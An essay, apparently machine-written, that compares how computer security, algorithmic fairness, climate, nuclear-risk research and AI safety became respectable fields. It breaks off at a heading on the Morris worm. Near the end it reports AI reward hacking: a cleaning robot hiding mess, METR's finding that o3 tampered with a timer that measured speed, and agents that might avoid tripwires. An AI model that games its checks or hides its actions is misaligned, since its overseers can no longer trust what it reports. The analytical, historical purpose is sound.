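# How Fringe Concerns Became Respectable Research Fields: Computer Security, Algorithmic Fairness, Climate, Nuclear Risk and AI Safety

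## What makes a research concern respectable, and the five fields compared

Computer security, algorithmic fairness, climate science, nuclear-risk research and AI safety all grew out of warnings. Computer security is about keeping intruders and dishonest users from reading or altering what a computer holds. Algorithmic fairness is about software that treats some groups of people worse than others. The part of climate science relevant here is about how much carbon dioxide and other gases from human activity warm the planet. Nuclear-risk research is about preventing nuclear war, and AI safety is about preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. In each case, a small number of people raised the concern while most established researchers or officials ignored or doubted it. Universities, funders and governments took it up later.

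Sociologists of science have asked how a fringe concern becomes respectable. Four terms help separate things that people tend to confuse when they say a field has become respectable.

### Four terms

Respectability, or legitimacy, is the acceptance of a research concern as a normal subject for hiring, funding, peer review and official advice. Physics has this acceptance, but the study of psychic powers does not. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn observed in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) that some physicists and no psychics get money under the US National Science Foundation's standards. Respectability can be partial. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical account of AI safety, describes a community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and overlapping sources of funding. Such a community can be well funded and still struggle to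 get its members hired as professors. Respectability also does not settle whether a concern is correct.

Institutionalization is the building of lasting supports for a field, such as conferences, posts, degrees, grant programmes and agencies. In bioethics, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent did, according to figures that Luke Muehlhauser reproduces in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists building the field among their functions. But *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a study of social workers' place in the technology industry, treats AI safety as a community that has not yet become a discipline. The community's output circulates largely as preprints from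 industry laboratories, and the name for the general concern has moved from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety.

Problem focus is how closely a field's research matches the concern the field was founded to address. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force complained that researchers with Pentagon grants were pursuing their personal interests and had no coherent plan for making computers secure (Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). Problem focus can fall while the other measures rise, so a field may have chairs, journals and a steady budget but employ hardly anyone who works on the danger its founders had in mind.

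Boundary work is scientists' effort to define who and what counts as proper science and to keep the rest out. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists shut out the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, by insisting that only specialists could judge a scientific claim. Gieryn found scientists doing this to expand into another profession's field, to stop rivals from sharing their authority and resources, or to protect their work from outside control.

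Scientists describe science differently depending on their purpose. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and public lecturer, stressed empirical, useful facts when arguing against the Church, and abstract theory when arguing against engineers who thought practical men could do without science. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel drew a sharp line between university research and military technology when it argued against secrecy controls, then blurred that line when it reminded legislators how much technology owes to research. Gieryn does not accuse any of these people of bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied. Boundary work is also no sign that the people doing it are mistaken, since the anatomists were right about phrenology. But if scientists' interests affect where they draw the line around science, they can exclude a new concern for reasons that have little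 to do with its evidence.

### Frickel and Gross's theory of intellectual movements

Gieryn describes how insiders defend a boundary. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), by the American sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, draws on the study of political protest to set out the conditions that help people cross it. It defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. Work that meets no resistance is ordinary research. Such a movement has a more or less coherent programme and depends on organized action. It is also political in the modest sense that changing what a field studies changes who gets its jobs, money and attention. It eventually ends, either because it fails or because its ideas become ordinary.

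Some movements bring new methods or theories to familiar subjects, and others push a field to take up a topic it has neglected. All five fields here began closer to the second kind. Computer security at first met mostly inattention rather than resistance.

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions, each about what makes success more likely, other things being equal:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers have complaints against the main tendencies of their field. Breaking with colleagues is risky, and *R5* (2023), a reader's published notes on the article, gives the reasoning: people take such risks only out of a real grievance, and senior scholars have the freedom and resources to act on one.
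2. A movement is more likely to succeed when it can get at key resources. These include jobs, research money, prestige, places to publish, and rare equipment or data.
3. A movement is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where members have sustained contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments.
4. Success depends on framing, meaning the work that members do to present their ideas so that they connect with what people in the field already care about.

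The early history of computer security fits the propositions about status and resources fairly well. Willis Ware, who opened the 1967 conference session at which the problem first came into focus, was a senior figure in American computer science. In 1976, funding suddenly stopped for the Air Force group that had led the work. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, this left a gap from which the Defense Department found it hard to recover.

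AI safety fits the pattern less neatly, particularly on meeting places. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) of the community, which gathered on online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that close networks and a shared jargon gave the group influence but also created a risk that everyone would come to think alike. The community could recruit in these places, but few of the people who sit on hiring committees or review for journals would have passed through them. That may have helped the movement grow while doing little for its respectability.

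### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

Together, the propositions predict that a warning will gain support when well-placed people voice it, money and posts are available, newcomers have somewhere to meet its advocates, and the advocates appeal to their colleagues' existing interests. The truth of the warning is not one of these conditions. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel called the belief that the best new ideas drive science "largely mistaken" and said new ideas are necessary but not enough without champions who build alliances. His example was climate change, where those who denied the problem organized first and blocked policy, although the other side had the data.

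If he is right, a movement's success or failure is only weak evidence of whether its founding worry was sound. One can accept that without going as far as he does. Good evidence presumably helps draw high-status researchers to a complaint, and if so, being true helps a complaint meet the conditions that Frickel and Gross list.

The larger gap is that Frickel and Gross set out to explain why movements emerge, gain followers, win prestige and reach some institutional stability, but not whether the people who later hold the posts still work on the problem that started the movement. Their propositions give reasons to think those people may not. Suppose a movement's worry overlaps only partly with what its audience cares about. Advocates who frame the worry well will talk mostly about the overlap, and so will attract recruits who care about it. When those recruits come to review papers and hire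 students, they will tend to reward more of the same. The rest of the original worry can lose its researchers without anyone deciding to drop it.

That is an inference from the theory's propositions, which also allow the opposite outcome. A funder who shares the founding concern can pay people to work on it, whatever their colleagues think. Much seems to depend on whether the people who control the resources hold the founding concern or a related one.

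Other gaps are more about method. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), objects that the article mostly lists favourable conditions and gives few detailed accounts of how particular institutions, networks and funding sources changed a field. He would rather call the result a set of generalizations than a general theory. *R5* lists, among the questions left for later research, what lies between total success and total failure, where most real fields probably sit. Frickel himself told Muehlhauser that single case studies cannot yield general knowledge and that he wanted explicitly comparative work.

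### The five fields in dates

**Climate science.** The worry was that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil would warm the planet. In 1938 the steam engineer Guy Callendar argued before the Royal Meteorological Society that the warming had already begun, though he expected it to do good on the whole. The meteorologists who discussed his paper mostly doubted him. A panel of President Johnson's science advisers warned about carbon dioxide in 1965, and in 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated the likely warming. Two United Nations bodies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and governments signed a framework convention in 1992.

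**Nuclear risk.** Some physicists connected with the atomic bomb feared that it would start an uncontrollable arms race. In 1944 Niels Bohr argued for early international control to Winston Churchill, who rebuffed him. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. The United States established its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961. In 1995 the Pugwash conferences and the physicist Joseph Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

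**Computer security.** Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once, which raised the worry that one user's program might read another's secrets. University designers of the 1960s did not treat this as a major concern. A task force under Ware reported on the problem in 1970 but, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, got no immediate response. The Defense Department launched its Computer Security Initiative in 1978. A 1982 directive established an evaluation centre within the National Security Agency, and in 1985 the department issued the definitive version of its criteria for trusted systems, the Orange Book.

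**Algorithmic fairness.** The worry was that programs that score or sort people would discriminate. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a classification of bias in computer systems in 1996, but most machine-learning researchers paid the subject little attention for more than a decade. One of the discipline's main conferences hosted the first workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2014. The conference now called FAccT, which *Building and Governing AI Systems* treats as the principal peer-reviewed venue for responsible-AI research, first met in 2018. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance on bias in AI in 2022.

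The worry behind **AI safety** was that AI systems more capable than people might escape human control, with catastrophic results. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to work by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and an international group of experts published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025.

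### The trouble with studying survivors

We can compare these five fields because they lasted, and that limits what their common features can prove. Suppose a hundred intellectual movements all hold conferences and ten survive. Someone who looked only at the survivors might credit conferences with their success, although the ninety failures held them too. To learn whether a tactic T helps, one has to compare P(survival | T) with P(survival | no T). A study of survivors gives only P(T | survival), the share of successful fields that used the tactic, from which one can infer little about the odds of survival.

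The problem matters in practice because people have drawn advice from such histories. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, when he interviewed Frickel. By 2017 he was studying field growth for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted lessons for the young field of AI risk. He chose cases partly because they resembled that field and partly because good sources on them existed. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, "often work". But a field that tried all of these and vanished is unlikely to have had many histories written about it, so "often" cannot be read as a success rate. Muehlhauser also stresses that fields differ greatly in how much their growth depended on outside events, and he thinks that the early funders of bioethics did the obvious things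 and then "got lucky".

Comparison with places where the same effort fared worse is more informative. Robert Baker's history of medical ethics, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, compares American and European bioethics. Heart transplants and dialysis unsettled medical ethics on both continents. In the United States, Baker argues, the medical profession had stopped making authoritative statements on ethics, and bioethicists took over that role. European medical societies had kept their authority, and would-be bioethicists there remained second-tier. If Baker is right, the deciding factor was the medical profession's authority, which bioethicists did not control, and a study of the American case alone could easily have missed it.

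Frickel and Gross deliberately included failed movements for this reason. Muehlhauser's set contains two stunted fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which make a small control group but are better than none. He suspects that early popular outreach, before much technical work had been done, held both fields back, as did their advocates' habit of disparaging scientists in neighboring fields.

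The bias matters less for questions about problem focus. Only fields that won money and posts can be checked for whether they still work on their founding worry after winning them, so survivors are the right ones to examine. Even so, the five cases are better evidence that a tactic and a change of subject occurred together than that one caused the other.

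## Turning a worry into a problem researchers can solve

At first, the worries behind these fields were too vague to research. Someone who fears that a shared computer will leak secrets, or that a program will treat people unfairly, cannot tell whether a piece of research has helped. In computer security, algorithmic fairness and AI safety, a few people wrote down a narrower version of the worry, with definitions and some test of success. Frickel and Gross would call this framing. The narrower version drew in researchers who already had suitable tools, and it also determined, often without much discussion, which parts of the worry they would leave alone.

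### The Ware and Anderson reports

At Willis Ware's 1967 conference session, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told the audience that programs "must be considered to be hostile". The designers of existing time-sharing systems mainly wanted to stop one person's program from accidentally overwriting another's. Peters argued that a system holding classified material had to block unauthorized reading just as firmly. He wanted the monitor, the program that controls all the others, to enforce these protections. Because some authority would have to approve the monitor, he also wanted its critical code to consist of a few small, well-tested units. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, he estimated that a proper monitor would cost perhaps 10 percent more than a barely acceptable one.

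The Defense Department found it had no policy to apply when a large contractor proposed selling outside customers time on a computer that the contractor used for a classified aircraft project. In October 1967 the department set up the task force under Ware. Its findings appeared as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970). The task force thought existing technology could protect a closed system, in which cleared users worked at guarded consoles over protected lines, but not an open one with uncleared users on ordinary lines. Software alone was not enough, because security also depended on hardware, communications, buildings, staff and administrative procedure. The task force wanted an official body to certify systems, and it asked for research on problems such as predicting failures and erasing magnetic media.

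Major Roger Schell, of the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, said of Ware's task force: "They offer almost nothing by way of solutions." That was a little harsh, since the report had an appendix that formally specified access rules for the military classification system, though nobody ever put that model into practice. Secrecy may have hurt the report as well. The task force said that everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library, but its sponsors classified it Confidential because government employees had helped to write it and readers might take it for official policy. When the Rand Corporation reissued the report in 1979, Ware explained that the classification, which lasted until 1975, had generally kept it from civil agencies and industry. University researchers without defence ties presumably had trouble getting it too.

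Schell commissioned a second panel in 1972. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported the panel's view that the Ware report might even have done harm, because its criteria were necessary for a secure system but not sufficient.

The new panel defined the problem more precisely by assuming a malicious user who was authorized to log in and wrote programs to seize control of the machine. Security researchers now call such an assumption about an attacker's aims, knowledge and abilities a threat model. Manufacturers had designed only for accidents, and "tiger teams", which tested systems by trying to break into them, had always succeeded. After one break-in, repairs took more than 250 changes to the operating system and 10 to 15 person-years of work, but a second attack then succeeded with less than one person-week of effort. A failed attack would not have proved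 that a system was secure, since the team might have lacked skill.

The panel's alternative was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for someone to analyse and test completely.

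These requirements let the panel say precisely what was wrong with a real product. The hardware of one Honeywell computer confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write a file, it called the operating system, most of which ran with that protection switched off, so some accesses bypassed the monitor. The whole operating system could be counted as the monitor instead, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to check.

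The software part of the monitor became known as the security kernel. Designers would put all the security functions into a small core instead of adding controls to a finished operating system, so that mistakes elsewhere could not cause a leak. The Mitre Corporation built the Air Force a demonstration kernel with about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

The panel estimated that its programme would cost about $29.5 million over six years. The $8 million that MacKenzie and Pottinger give as the programme's price covered only the prototype. The rest was for interim repairs, longer-term research, and equipment such as secure terminals.

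The panel also stated the assumptions behind its principles: the system had correctly identified each user, guards and locks protected the building, the communication lines were safe and the hardware worked. It thought existing techniques could mostly handle these matters. Ware's task force had presented security as a mixture of technical and administrative safeguards, and Anderson's panel isolated the one part that software designers could treat as their own.

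### Bell and LaPadula's two rules

A kernel is only as good as the rules it enforces. The Air Force paid for research on these rules between 1972 and 1976, and the version that took hold came from two Mitre researchers. Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) used ideas from general systems theory, a mathematical approach then in fashion, to define "security" and "compromise" precisely.

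Their model deals with subjects, which are users and the programs that run on their behalf, and objects, such as files. Each has a level. Let L be 0 for unclassified, 1 for confidential, 2 for secret and 3 for top secret. Leaving aside compartments such as the special clearance for nuclear weapons, there are two main rules:

- **No read up.** A subject s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- **No write down.** A subject that can read an object o₁ may write to an object o₂ only if L(o₂) ≥ L(o₁).

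The first rule is the ordinary one for paper documents. The second, which Bell and LaPadula called the *-property, exists because a program can betray the person who runs it. Suppose a spy with no clearance persuades a colonel with secret clearance to use a handy text formatter, which has a few hidden instructions. The colonel has a secret file called *plans*, and there is an unclassified file called *menu*. With only the first rule in force, the following happens:

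1. The colonel starts the formatter, which runs with his clearance, so L(s) = 2.
2. The formatter opens *plans*. Since L(*plans*) = 2, the system allows it.
3. While it tidies the colonel's text, the formatter also copies *plans* into *menu*. No rule forbids this.
4. The spy opens *menu*. Since both he and the file are at level 0, the system allows it.

The spy now has the plans, even though nobody has read anything above his own level. With the second rule, step 3 fails, because L(*menu*) = 0 is lower than L(*plans*) = 2. The formatter can still copy the plans into another secret file or a top-secret one, but the spy cannot read those. This protection doesn't require anyone to inspect the formatter or even suspect it. Daniel Edwards, an NSA member of Anderson's panel, named this kind of program the Trojan horse.

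Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted change obeys the two rules and the file owners' restrictions, then every later state is secure. An evaluator could check each type of change once instead of imagining every possible attack. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel that followed such a model would be "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered.

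The theorem came at a good time for computer scientists, and it probably appealed to them more than Ware's list of safeguards could have. By 1968, people frustrated with unreliable software were talking about a "software crisis", and by 1972 many academics were trying to prove mathematically that programs met their specifications. Security gave them a property worth proving and agencies willing to fund the work. A series of government grants supported a group working on these methods at SRI International, a California research institute. The group's early proofs relied on one of the first well-known automated theorem provers.

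Real systems fitted the model less well. A program that sends files to printers needs top-secret status to read top-secret files, but the second rule then prevents it from sending an unclassified file to an unclassified printer. Designers had to exempt such programs as "trusted subjects" and show separately that each one could be trusted.

Information could also leak through features that the model did not treat as objects. A system normally refuses to let one program change a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse with access to secrets can therefore read an unclassified file to signal a 1, or leave it alone to signal a 0, and an accomplice can pick up the signal by trying to write to the file. Researchers call this a covert channel. Closing every such channel slowed systems so much that designers settled for limiting how fast the channels could leak information. Schell's claim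 therefore held, at most, for attacks through the channels the model described.

### The Orange Book and its customers

The Defense Department built its official criteria around this approach. The Orange Book sorted systems into four divisions.

| Division | What a system needed | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal or no protection | None that required security |
| C | Records of use, and owners' control over who may see their files | Users who all have the same clearance |
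| B | Labels and compulsory access rules. B2 added a formal security model, and B3 a convincing argument that the specification matched it | Users with different clearances |
| A1 | Proof, with an approved automated tool, that the specification matched the model | The most sensitive mixed use |

A specification describes precisely what a program should do, so even at A1 the proof covered the design and not the running code. This was a retreat from a 1979 sketch of the criteria by G. H. Nibaldi of Mitre, which included proof of the code in its upper levels. Officials expected to add a higher class requiring such proof, but never did.

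The labour that verification required explains much of the retreat. On one early completed project, highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of code per working day, and fewer than 200 people could do such work. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines. At that rate, one specialist would have needed about 7 to 20 years to verify it.

Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had written the prover that SRI used, called design-only proof a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI defended it. He said that proving the code correct was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the manufacturer would be several versions ahead. He argued that finding flaws in the design brought the most benefit for the effort.

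Neumann's argument explains why one would start with the design, but it does not answer Boyer and Moore's main complaint, that one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification. The System Development Corporation, a defence software company, had this problem. Its programmers finished first, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the formal specification from the code. The company later trained the two groups together, and its network-security system Blacker reached A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. So proving a design could be meaningful, but few buyers would accept the time it took.

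SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 percent to the market for a B3 system, and the company dropped the formal work. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began planning a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and started full outside testing in late 1989, with good results. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, then cancelled it because he did not expect enough sales. Lipner had sat on Anderson's panel and signed the letter urging the Air Force to start this line of work.

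The Bell–LaPadula model was only partly to blame. American export controls would have hampered sales even to close allies, and DEC had prepared a time-sharing system for a market that was moving to individual workstations. But the model's focus on confidentiality did limit the market. Banks cared more about integrity, meaning that nobody alters data without authority. The model's two rules do not protect integrity, and they even let a low-level program overwrite a high-level file. Mitre researchers had modelled integrity in the early 1970s, but that work never became as prominent. Banks also had no hierarchy of clearances, so Divisions A and B were largely irrelevant to them. They wanted the functions of Division C and did not much mind its weaker guarantees.

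The highest guarantees were available only together with military functions, so no class suited a buyer who wanted a simple system with very strong evidence that it worked. European governments rated functions and guarantees separately in their own criteria, and the later international standard largely followed them. Meanwhile, the American military was buying ordinary commercial products. As of 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to stand-alone machines with the floppy drives disabled.

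### The dispute over System Z

In 1985 John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, also challenged the definition itself by describing an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever anyone makes a request, System Z lowers every user and file to the lowest level. The spy in the earlier example only has to ask for *plans*, and the system marks the file unclassified and lets him read it. He and the file are now at the same level, so no one is reading up or writing down. Every state of System Z obeys the rules, and McLean claimed that one could prove the Basic Security Theorem for it.

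Defenders of the model said that it included more than its definition of a secure system, in particular an implicit "tranquility principle", under which a file's level does not change while the file is in use. McLean (1987) answered that the principle was not part of the model as Bell and LaPadula had published it, and that one of the rules in their own application of the model to the Multics operating system violated the principle. He added that a model that never let levels change would be too restrictive to be useful. Others apparently dismissed System Z as unimportant.

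In *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, Bell (1988) complained that "one recent criticism", probably McLean's, had confused two meanings of "model". In science and engineering, a model is an abstraction that helps people think about a problem, while in the foundations of mathematics it is an interpretation that makes a set of statements true. Bell meant the first, and he also accused the critic of errors in reasoning.

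MacKenzie and Pottinger call the matter controversial and decline to say who was right. The answer depends largely on what the model was for. It is still useful as an aid for careful engineers, who would never build System Z. But Schell had hoped that an evaluator "need only verify" that a kernel implemented the model correctly, and an evaluator who did only that would have no grounds to reject System Z. For that purpose, the criticism seems right to me. Either the model's definition of security has to exclude obviously insecure systems, or the evaluator has to check for something beyond it.

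By the 1990s the early agreement had broken down. Computers had moved onto networks, where it was often unclear what counted as a subject or an object, and researchers had competing definitions of security. The work on proof still had value, though. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a renaissance in these techniques after decades "in the shadows".

### Fairness as a set of equations

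Researchers on algorithmic fairness also needed a definition, but they had too many. In 2016, ProPublica's journalists reported that a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, wrongly marked black defendants as dangerous far more often than white ones. The company that sold the score replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups. Each side relied on a different but reasonable idea of fairness.

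The company's idea is what can be called a calibration definition of fairness. Such definitions require that among people who receive the same score, the same share go on to reoffend, whatever their group. For a yes-or-no flag, this means that flagged people should reoffend at the same rate in each group. Error-rate definitions start from what people did. They require each group to have the same false-positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged, and the same share of reoffenders whom the score misses.

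Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 people in group B will. In each group, a score flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 80 percent of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Total flags (80% of them right) | 375 | 150 |
| People wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
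| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

People who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each, so the gap comes from the groups' different reoffending rates rather than a hidden penalty for group A.

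Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, gave the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flags that are right, and c the share of reoffenders that the score catches, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c.

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.0375 for group B. If p differs between the groups, v, c and the false-positive rate cannot all match unless the score produces no false positives or catches nobody.

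Equalizing the false-positive rates makes the score unequal in another way. Suppose the designers loosen the score in group B until it wrongly flags 15 percent of non-reoffenders there too, and it still catches 120 reoffenders. It then also flags 120 people who don't reoffend, so only half of its flags in that group are correct. If the designers instead tighten the score in group A until it wrongly flags 3.75 percent of non-reoffenders, while keeping 80 percent of its flags correct, it catches only 75 of that group's 500 reoffenders. That is 15 percent, compared with 60 percent in group B.

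Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores that can take many values, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for calibration within each group, and also for the same average score among reoffenders in both groups and the same average score among everyone else. The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people who reoffend. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of the others. Then, per person in the group,

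p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Suppose a risk score is calibrated within each of two groups, so that among people given a score of 30%, about 30% have the predicted outcome. Let p be the share of a group that has the outcome, x the average score of members who don't have it, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, both groups' equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. "Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" also showed that satisfying these conditions approximately requires the groups to have nearly equal rates of the outcome or the prediction to be nearly perfect.

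The objection to this kind of work came partly from inside the field. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), a paper for the conference now called FAccT, Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argued that computer scientists habitually consider only the algorithm, its inputs and its outputs, and leave out the social arrangements that decide whether the result is fair. They described five "traps": modelling only part of the system in which fairness matters, assuming that a tool built for one setting will work in a different one, treating a contested idea such as fairness as though mathematics could settle it, ignoring how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, and overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no technology.

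The table in the example above begins with "500 reoffenders", but a real data set records arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where police officers patrol. The table also doesn't show what a judge does with a flag. A judge might follow it for some defendants and ignore it for others, in which case equal error rates in the software would not mean equal treatment in court. The equations are also the same whether a flag leads to jail, where a false positive does serious harm, or to help with housing or drug treatment, where it may do little.

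The impossibility results showed that better data will not settle the dispute over risk scores, short of perfect prediction or equal rates of reoffending across groups. People had missed the choice involved because they assumed that a fair score was merely a better one. Someone has to decide whether a wrongful flag or a missed reoffender matters more, and whether a flag must mean the same thing for everyone. Those are questions for legislators and courts as much as for programmers. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

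The reply answers the charge that formal work hides politics, at least for these results. It is less effective against the remaining objections. The equations compare only ways of scoring defendants, so they leave out the option of not scoring them at all. How much this matters in practice depends on whether later researchers treat the equations as the start of an argument about the courts or as the whole task.

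### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In 2016, AI safety had an unusually wide gap between its founding worry and anything that a machine-learning researcher could test. The worry, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stated it, concerned machines more capable than people, and no such machine existed to experiment on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) took another starting point. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their co-authors, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real AI systems. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

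- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is the quickest way to its goal, and nobody told it that the vase mattered.
- **Reward hacking.** The designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or shuts off its vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a lost phone, but its owners cannot spare the time to judge every object for it.
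- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new mopping methods without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted its five problems by where the designers' trouble lies. In negative side effects and reward hacking, the stated objective is wrong. In scalable oversight, the designers know what they want but cannot check it often. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern trouble that arises while the system learns, or when its training differs from the conditions in which it works. For each problem the paper also proposed experiments that a graduate student could run. For side effects, one could put an agent in a toy world where it has to move a block past many vases, and test whether it learns to avoid breaking them without a specific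 penalty for each one.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took the same approach as Anderson's panel and Chouldechova. It tied a broad fear to reinforcement learning, a standard method that trains a system by rewarding it, and so put the fear in terms that the authors' colleagues already used. The paper openly explained this choice. Public discussion had dwelt on extreme cases, such as superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, but the authors thought accidents could be discussed usefully without them. In their opinion, invoking such cases could lead to speculation that lacked precision.

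"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentioned deliberate misuse of AI, privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy only briefly, as related work that other people were doing. This made some sense, since several of these topics already had their own researchers. But it meant that the paper defined safety as a technical property of one system and its training. None of its five problems covered competition between companies, or a government's decision to deploy a system that its engineers distrusted.

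The treatment of superintelligence in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is harder to judge, because the paper did not drop the subject entirely. Reward hacking and scalable oversight are general problems that plausibly get worse as systems become more capable, so someone who feared loss of control could reasonably work on either. But none of the paper's five problem definitions requires researchers to consider very capable systems. A method that teaches a simulated robot to avoid vases counts as progress on side effects whether or not it would work on a more capable system.

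The clearest difference from computer security is in the threat model. Peters began by assuming that programs were hostile, whereas the cleaning robot does what its training rewards and causes harm because of its designers' mistakes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions only in passing that a system might hide what it is doing from the people who check it. It suggests leaving deliberate weaknesses in a system as tripwires, and warns that a capable enough agent might notice and avoid them.

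In 2016 the evidence for reward hacking came mostly from games, simulations and thought experiments, but that has changed. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that when it asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster, the model tampered with the timer that measured the program's speed.

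## Events that made officials and universities pay attention

By the mid-1970s computer security had a defined problem and a research programme, yet most universities and civil agencies paid it little attention. People recounting a field's history often credit a dramatic event with ending such neglect. Political scientists have studied how such events affect governments, mostly using natural disasters and industrial accidents.

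### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his theory as three streams of activity in government: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and what officials believe the public's mood to be. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and advocates have a short time to get their proposal adopted. Statistics alone often fail to bring a problem to the top of the agenda. Kingdon thought a problem usually needed a push from a focusing event, such as a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

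The political scientist Thomas Birkland thought that description too broad, and in 1997 he proposed a narrower definition. An event qualifies if it is sudden and fairly rare, if it does harm or reveals possible future harm, if the harm falls on a particular place or community, and if officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get.

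In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the disasters and accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda. Such events change policy less reliably. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings repeatedly draw attention, often without changing the law. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to deep conflict, with each side flooding the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research suggesting that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, which arise after experience of a problem has built up. Even when a new law passes, it may only send more money to existing institutions.

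This research is about governments. University departments choose their own members and judge their own papers, so a policy window could open in Washington and make little difference to a computer science department. The Morris worm of 1988 is a good case for distinguishing an event's effect on government from its effect on universities.

### The Morris worm and the CERT Coordination Center

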